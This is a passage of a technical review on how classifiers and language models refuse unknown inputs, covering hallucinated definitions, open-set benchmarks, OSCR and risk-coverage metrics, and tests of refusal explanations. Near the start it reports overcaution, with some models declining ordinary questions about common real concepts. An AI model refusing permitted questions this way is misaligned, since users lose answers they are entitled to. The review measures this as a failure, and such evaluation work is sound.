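Models rejected invented terms much more reliably when the question asked whether the term existed. When the question assumed it did, Gemini 3.6 Flash explained 42% of the invented terms as if they were real. A system could therefore ask first whether a term exists and continue only if the answer is yes, although Gemma 3 would still accept a third of the invented terms.

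The reasoning models tested also did badly on most of these questions, but more reasoning did not make them worse. GPT-OSS invented meanings less often with medium reasoning than with low (41% against 55%). Kirichenko and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer reasoning left abstention unchanged or reduced it. The GPT-OSS rates count only the replies that reached a final answer, so the comparison is imperfect.

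Low hallucination rates can come from general caution. Llama 3.1 8B was among the best models on invented concepts, but also among those that declined more questions about common real ones. Refusals can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstaining replies by hand and found that 11 contained false claims about something related.

How often a model abstains on invented concepts gives some indication of how often it abstains on rare real ones. Across models and question types, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those on rare real concepts, compared with 0.31 for common ones. Web search often helps a model notice that a term does not exist, but it is less useful for rare subjects, and some hospitals and government offices cannot allow it.

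The AA-Omniscience test, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it could not answer correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm adds that, unlike in some other models, this improvement did not reduce accuracy.

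The rate does not show how many wrong answers a user will see. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its rate is 20 wrong answers out of the 40 questions it did not answer correctly, or 50%. Another model answers 20 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 60, so its rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Both give the same number of wrong answers. A model that declined every question would score 0%, the best possible rate.

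## Testing refusals and their explanations together

A shelter camera that answers "unknown" to every animal refuses every raccoon, but it also fails to identify any dogs. A useful test therefore counts the dogs a system refuses or mislabels as well as the raccoons it refuses. If the system also explains its answers, the explanations need a separate test, because a correct refusal can come with a false explanation.

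### Choosing the unknowns

Classes held out from the training collection are the easiest unknowns to obtain. A developer with photographs of 20 kinds of animal can train on 15 and test on the other five. Because the same cameras took all the pictures, the classifier can't use a change of style to detect the unknown animals. But a random draw might pick five animals that are all easy or all hard to recognize as unknown.

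Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) to control the difficulty of the test. For ImageNet, they used a tree of categories in which, for example, "elephant" sits under "mammal" and "mammal" under "vertebrate". The distance between two classes is the number of steps between them in the tree. For each candidate class outside the 1,000 known ones, they added up its distances to all the known classes. They then sorted the candidates by this total and took 1,000 close classes as the hard test, SSB-Hard, and 1,000 distant ones as the easy test.

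The total can be misleading for a class that has only one close relative among the known classes. Suppose a classifier knows nine dog breeds and one kind of teacup. A fox is 4 steps from each dog and 10 from the teacup, for a total of 46. A mug is 2 steps from the teacup and 10 from each dog, for a total of 92. By this rule, the mug should be easier to recognize as unknown than the fox, although the classifier could easily mistake it for a teacup.

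The benchmark's smaller collections use visible attributes instead. Each bird photograph has labels for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues computed how often each attribute occurs in each species, and graded the unknown species by their similarity to the known ones. These are the numbers of classes, with test images in brackets:

| Collection | Known | Easy | Medium | Hard |
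|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 (2,884) | 32 (915) | 34 (1,004) | 34 (991) |
| Cars | 98 (3,948) | 76 (3,170) | – | 22 (923) |
| Aircraft | 50 (1,668) | 20 (667) | 17 (565) | 13 (433) |
| ImageNet | 1,000 (50,000) | 1,000 (50,000) | – | 1,000 (50,000) |

With only 13 hard aircraft classes, one or two unusual aircraft can noticeably change the result.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combines many such collections into a common benchmark. For ImageNet, the near-OOD group contains NINCO, with 5,879 hand-checked images, and a version of SSB-Hard with 49,000 images from 980 classes. The far-OOD group contains textures, plants and varied web photographs. Zhang and colleagues sorted the collections into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them, rather than by similarity, which is hard to define for 1,000 varied classes.

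Choosing unknowns based on one network's mistakes is riskier. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) points out that the images in an older test, ImageNet-O, were picked to fool ResNet-50, so the test is a poor guide to how other networks perform.

OpenOOD also keeps the unknown classes for training, tuning and testing separate. In its first version, the sample unknowns for training shared classes with the test, so a method could simply learn to recognise the "unknown" classes. The results from the corrected version show how much the choice of test matters. ASH, in this table, is a score that removes weak activations and rescales the rest. The figures are AUROC:

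| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH is the best of the three on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it beats softmax by 10.5 points on far unknowns but only 2.2 on near ones, so testing only far unknowns would make it look much more useful than it is for near unknowns such as raccoons.

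SSB-Hard and NINCO are still in use, for instance in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026). Rabinowitz and colleagues are concerned that some "unknown" classes in Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet tests are actually known. This concern applies to SSB-Hard, so a developer should report NINCO results separately instead of averaging the two. Looking at some of the "unknown" images that the system accepted also helps, because a few may really show dogs.

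The test also needs unusual images of known classes. OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" version adds blurred, redrawn and newly collected images of these classes and counts refusing them as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found this difficult for every method they tried. Only systems meant to refuse such images, as some in hospitals are, should skip this test.

### Classes the network met before training

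Most developers start from a network already trained on a larger collection. If that collection included raccoons, the network's features may already respond to them, even though "raccoon" is not among the classifier's answers. Vaze and colleagues noticed this with a vision transformer that did better than its accuracy predicted, after pretraining on a collection that included the "unseen" classes. For the bird, car and aircraft tests, they pretrained on photographs of places, because ImageNet contains some of the classes in those tests.

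Earlier exposure to the unknown classes can also make detection worse. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-100. Their unknowns were new photographs from 30 of the ImageNet classes. With a vision transformer and a softmax score, AUROC was 89.5% after pretraining with class labels but 56.6% after pretraining with DINO, which learns without labels. The DINO network was slightly more accurate on the known classes, at 76.5% against 75.7%. When the unknowns were CIFAR-10 images, which look unlike ImageNet photographs, the two networks' AUROCs differed by only 2.4 points.

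Miyai and colleagues attribute the gap to where the old classes lie in feature space. Pretraining with labels packs each class into its own cluster, which tends to stay outside the regions of the new known classes. Without labels, the images are more scattered, and some land inside those regions. One ResNet-50 pretrained without labels had an AUROC of 34.9% with the energy score, which means the score usually rated unknown images as more familiar than known ones.

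Other results on pretraining with larger collections are mixed. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) obtained its strongest detectors on NINCO by pretraining on the full ImageNet collection, which has many more classes than the usual 1,000. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) found that pretraining on larger collections did not harm detection of easier unknown classes but worsened detection of the hardest ones.

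The cleanest check is to pretrain again without the test classes. *OpenPatch* (2023) did this for three-dimensional objects, removing every class related to the known or unknown ones, and performance fell slightly. The paper attributes most of the drop to having less pretraining data. Where pretraining again is too expensive, a developer can at least list the pretraining data and report results separately for unknowns that the data probably included and those it probably didn't. Exposure to the test classes during pretraining doesn't invalidate a test if the deployed system will use the same network and encounter the same animals, but the result is weak evidence of how the system will handle an animal that was also absent from pretraining.

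### OSCR and the risk-coverage curve

AUROC ignores whether the system labels the accepted dogs correctly. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) includes this. It is the same area that appeared earlier as AUOSCR. Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, define it from two shares that change with the threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known inputs accepted and labelled correctly}}{\text{all known inputs}} \qquad \text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown inputs accepted}}{\text{all unknown inputs}}$$

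$$\text{OSCR} = \int_0^1 \text{CCR}\; d\,\text{FPR}$$

A risk-coverage curve uses the same ranking differently. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that it gets wrong. Every accepted unknown counts as wrong. The table accepts ten photographs one at a time, from the most familiar to the least:

| Unfamiliarity score | Photograph | System's label | Coverage | Risk | CCR | FPR |
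|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog | Dog | 10% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | Cat | Cat | 20% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | Dog | Cat | 30% | 33% | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | Bird | Bird | 40% | 25% | 60% | 0% |
| 5 | Raccoon | Cat | 50% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| 6 | Fox | Dog | 60% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 7 | Cat | Cat | 70% | 43% | 80% | 40% |
| 8 | Horse | Dog | 80% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 9 | House | Bird | 90% | 56% | 80% | 80% |
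| 10 | Car | Bird | 100% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The scores are the same as in the earlier AUROC example, so AUROC is again 92%. OSCR is the average of the CCR values each time an unknown photograph enters. Here those values are 60%, 60%, 80%, 80% and 80%, so OSCR is 72%. Equivalently, OSCR is the chance that a random known input has the right label *and* a lower unfamiliarity score than a random unknown one. It therefore can't exceed either AUROC or accuracy.

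Suppose a second classifier has the same scores but labels only the first dog correctly. Its AUROC is still 92%, but its OSCR falls to 20%. It would reject most of the unknown animals but give most of the known ones the wrong label.

The first classifier's ten risk values average 36%. Researchers call this average AURC, and lower is better. A newer measure, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of accepted inputs, which gives 25% here. An error in third place adds 14 times as much to AURC as one in last place, but only 8 times as much to AUGRC. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used both measures to rank unfamiliarity scores.

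Unlike OSCR, the risk depends on how common unknowns are. Half the photographs in the table are unknown, so accepting everything gives a risk of 60%. If only 1% were unknown, the risk would be about 21%. A developer should therefore draw the curve for the mix of inputs that the system is likely to receive.

These areas also average over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. Bahavan and colleagues describe a measure for a single threshold, the correct classification rate (CCR) when the false positive rate (FPR) is 5%. In the shelter example, this is the share of ordinary animals the shelter can still process correctly if it lets in one raccoon in twenty.

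Even on the same test, figures from different papers may not be comparable. Vaze and colleagues reported an OSCR of 79.8% on the easy birds and 73.1% on the hard ones, using an ordinary classifier and its largest logit. Bahavan and colleagues later reported only 58.6% and 55.8% for an ordinary classifier with a softmax score, and 68.9% and 62.2% for their best methods. The networks were pretrained differently, and the older classifier was also more accurate on the known birds (86.2% against at most 77.3%). The gains from the later paper's own addition are much smaller than the differences between the papers. On the easy birds, it raised the best method's OSCR from 68.2% to 68.9%, with a standard deviation of about one point between training runs. A new method therefore needs to be compared, over several runs, with a baseline trained in the same way.

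### Good refusals with bad labels

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSAJEV*, studied a real counterpart to the second classifier in the example, a small model that receives an aerial photograph and a lettered list of land types and answers with a letter. The model has no letter for "none of these". RSAJEV leaves the model unchanged but reads its internal representation of the photograph. It averages 16 reference images per class into a prototype and measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new photograph to each prototype.

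One test used 14 known and 7 unknown land types, with a model trained on a different aerial collection. The confidence of the letter answers had an AUROC of 38.5%, so the model tended to be more confident about the unknown types than the known ones. RSAJEV's distance raised AUROC to 91.5%, but OSCR was only 26.8% because the system still took its labels from the letter answers, which were right for 27.4% of the known images.

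Dividing OSCR by accuracy gives 98%, which is the AUROC when the only known images counted are those labelled correctly. The refusals were therefore good, and nearly all of the loss in OSCR came from wrong labels. After training on the 14 known types, AUROC rose by less than three points, to 94.3%, while OSCR tripled to 83.0%.

Another remedy is to take the labels from the prototypes too. In a test with all 21 land types as options, this was 89.4% accurate. OSCR can't fall below AUROC minus the error rate, so similar accuracy on the 14 known types would guarantee an OSCR of at least 81%.

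Chen and colleagues also measured accuracy at different levels of coverage on a collection with 45 land types, all of them available as options. With prototype labels and distances, the system was right on 78.5% of all images, 86.9% of the most familiar half and 95.8% of the most familiar tenth. The letter answers were right on 7.4% of all images and 14.3% of their most confident tenth, so refusing the other nine tenths would still leave most answers wrong.

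### Better detection, worse abstention

A detector can also be excellent at detecting a change that does not matter. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, tested this on fetal ultrasound. The main task was to identify whether an image showed the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. They trained other networks on the same images to recognise the scanner, the image type or the mother's weight group. In total they trained 160 models, with five runs for each combination of the four tasks and eight ways of measuring uncertainty.

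With almost every method, uncertainty from the scanner networks was best at detecting images from another hospital and from less advanced machines in Africa. Wong and colleagues then used each kind of uncertainty to decide when the body-part classifier should abstain, and measured its accuracy on the remaining images at every level of coverage. On this test, the scanner networks did worse than the body-part networks. An image from an unfamiliar machine can still show an obvious femur, so refusing it does not improve the classifier's accuracy.

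The result depends on the kind of shift. In the abstention test, every image showed one of the four known body parts, so each had a correct label. When the unfamiliar images were other fetal views from the original hospital's collection, the body-part networks were also the best detectors. Wong and colleagues recommend judging a system by its OOD detection if it monitors for changes in the data, and by its abstention if it decides which cases go to a doctor.

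### Unknowns that never reach the detector

Systems that locate objects in a picture can fail in a way that AUROC does not measure. They usually compute an unfamiliarity score only for objects they have drawn a box around. If a driving system draws no box around a camel, the camel gets no score.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found that networks often drew no box on the unfamiliar images in the standard benchmark. In the worst case, a network trained on road scenes drew none in 59% of these images, so the published AUROC for that test covered only the other 41%. The "unknown" images also contained known classes, including people and dining tables, and the benchmark counted correct detections of these as errors.

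Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images, first automatically and then by hand. They added measures calculated over all labelled unknown objects, including the share that the system finds and the share that it gives a known label. The system located unknown objects more easily when they resembled known ones, but it also gave them a known label more often. It more often missed very different objects. A test of a motion-triggered shelter camera should likewise count the raccoons that never triggered it.

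### Testing the stated reason

Suppose the system uses FERL's second score to refuse a raccoon, and explains that a black mask and a ringed tail are unusual for cats. In the earlier example, the mask added 64 to the score, the tail 12 and the body size 0.25. If the threshold is 20, giving the raccoon a cat's value for the mask lowers the score from 76.25 to 12.25, and the system accepts it. Changing only the tail lowers the score to 64.25, and the system still refuses. The explanation mentions both features, but only the mask was decisive.

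The developer should also run the test in reverse, by giving an ordinary cat the same mask value. If the mask is enough to cause a refusal, the system should then refuse to classify the cat. Almost any large edit may change a score, so the developer should compare the effect with that of changing the same number of randomly chosen features.

Tests on photographs need another control, because a grey box over the raccoon's face hides the mask but also adds something that no training photograph contains. The system may then refuse the picture because of the box, which makes a true explanation look false. Putting the same box on cat photographs that the system accepts shows whether this is happening. If the system refuses them too, the test needs a more natural edit, such as painting ordinary fur over the mask.

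A developer can also plant a known cause of refusal and check whether the explanation includes it, as Artelt and colleagues did with noisy features. The decision tree in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* produces a list of important features as well as counterfactuals. These lists included between 18% and 58% of the noisy features, depending on the data and the classifier.

With a nearest-neighbour classifier on the breast cancer data, the lists named about 5 of 30 features and found 50% of the noisy ones, compared with 17% expected by chance. On the liver data, they named about 5 of 12 features and found 30%, compared with 43% expected by chance. Both comparisons are rough because the list lengths come from refusals without added noise. The tree also matched the detector poorly on the liver data, so a developer should check how well the two agree before reading any explanation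 from the tree.

The next test checks whether similar inputs get similar reasons. The tester crops a refused photograph slightly or brightens it, and keeps the cases where the system still refuses. If the reasons were "mask, tail, size" before and "mask, tail, ears" after, the lists share two of four distinct reasons, an overlap of 50%. Repeating the comparison after retraining the network shows whether the reasons depend on the animal or on the training run. Some variation is legitimate, because one refusal can have several valid counterfactuals. If removing either the mask or the tail would make the system answer, showing one of them at random would make it look less stable than it is.

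An explanation for refusing a new animal should also distinguish novelty from other causes of refusal. Testing this requires three groups of refused photographs: new animals, badly blurred known animals, and clear known animals that the system refused by mistake. Someone who sees only the explanations tries to sort them into the three groups. If the groups are the same size, guessing gives 33% accuracy. Explanations like "low similarity to every class" would probably raise accuracy little, because they could fit all three groups, while explanations like "clear black mask, unlike any known animal" could raise it much more.

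Published systems have some results on each test:

| Test | Passed, at least in part | Weak or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the cited evidence changes the refusal | Counterfactuals for prototype classifiers, which must lead to acceptance by definition; the "unknown name" features in Gemma 2, with very large changes | Counterfactuals from a decision tree, some of which changed nothing |
| The cited evidence is enough to reproduce the refusals | Choi and colleagues' concepts, which kept 94% to 97% of their detectors' performance above chance | SAID's three most active features, which are a tiny part of the score |
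| Similar inputs get similar reasons | PIP-Net's prototypes, which shifted little under noise and blur on known classes | Prototype networks after retraining, which can learn different prototypes |
| The reason is specific to novelty | Choi and colleagues' concepts, which separate accepted images from refused ones but not new classes from blurred ones | Relative similarity, which is near zero both between two classes and far from all of them |

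None of these systems has a positive result in every row. The first row is easier to pass than it looks, because PIP-Net and FERL add up contributions, so changing a large enough contribution must change the score. For a human-readable reason to be correct, the contribution labelled "whiskers" must also come from whiskers. Bader and colleagues tested this kind of correspondence directly with altered birds, and the concept bottleneck model failed when it reported a blue crown on a yellow-crowned jay.

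### Testing with people

An explanation can pass all these tests and still not help the shelter's staff. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues' user study had 15 participants and covered only known classes, so it doesn't show whether an explained refusal leads to better decisions than a plain "I do not know".

A study could test whether refusals and their explanations help people by randomly assigning participants to four versions of the same system. The first always names a class. The second sometimes answers "unknown" without giving a reason. The third adds the real reason, and the fourth adds a reason copied from a different animal that the system also refused to classify. If people do equally well with real and copied reasons, the content of the explanation is not helping them, even if they say they like it.

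The main outcome should be the participant's final decision, such as which pen the animal goes to or whether to call a specialist. The study should report it separately for four kinds of case:

- unknown animals that the system refused
- unknown animals that it wrongly accepted
- known animals that it wrongly refused
- known animals that it accepted

A persuasive reason could improve decisions in the first group and worsen them in the third, and an overall average would hide this. The second group matters because people who have seen the system answer "I do not know" may trust it more when it labels a raccoon as a cat. If half the refusals in the study are of raccoons, participants will learn to believe refusals, which would lead to mistakes in a shelter where most refusals are of ordinary dogs.

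Such a study needs more than 15 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 350 independent decisions in each of the two groups it compares. Decisions by the same person are correlated, which raises the number needed. If each participant judges 20 animals and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, each group needs about 1,000 decisions, or some 50 people. Four groups would need about 200 people, and more to support separate conclusions about each kind of case.

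### A checklist of failures

| Failure | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The "unknown" test images show known classes | A hand check of the unknowns that the system accepted |
| The network met the unknown classes in pretraining | Results after pretraining without related classes |
| The detector reacts to image style instead of new classes | AUROC on held-out classes from the same collection, and the refusal rate for blurred or redrawn known inputs |
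| The system refuses unknowns well but mislabels known inputs | Accuracy and OSCR |
| The system refuses inputs that it would have labelled correctly | The risk-coverage curve for the expected mix of inputs |
| The averages look good but the chosen threshold is poor | CCR and FPR at the deployed threshold |
| A few known classes account for most false refusals | The refusal rate for each class |
| Unknown objects never reach the detector | The share of all labelled unknown objects that the system finds |
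| A gain comes from better training or luck | A baseline with the same training, over several runs |
| The cited evidence did not cause the refusal | The change in score after replacing it, compared with random replacements |
| The reason changes after a trivial edit or retraining | The overlap between the lists of reasons |
| Blurred dogs and new animals get the same reason | Accuracy at telling them apart from the reason alone |
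| The reason persuades people without informing them | Decisions with real reasons, compared with copied ones |
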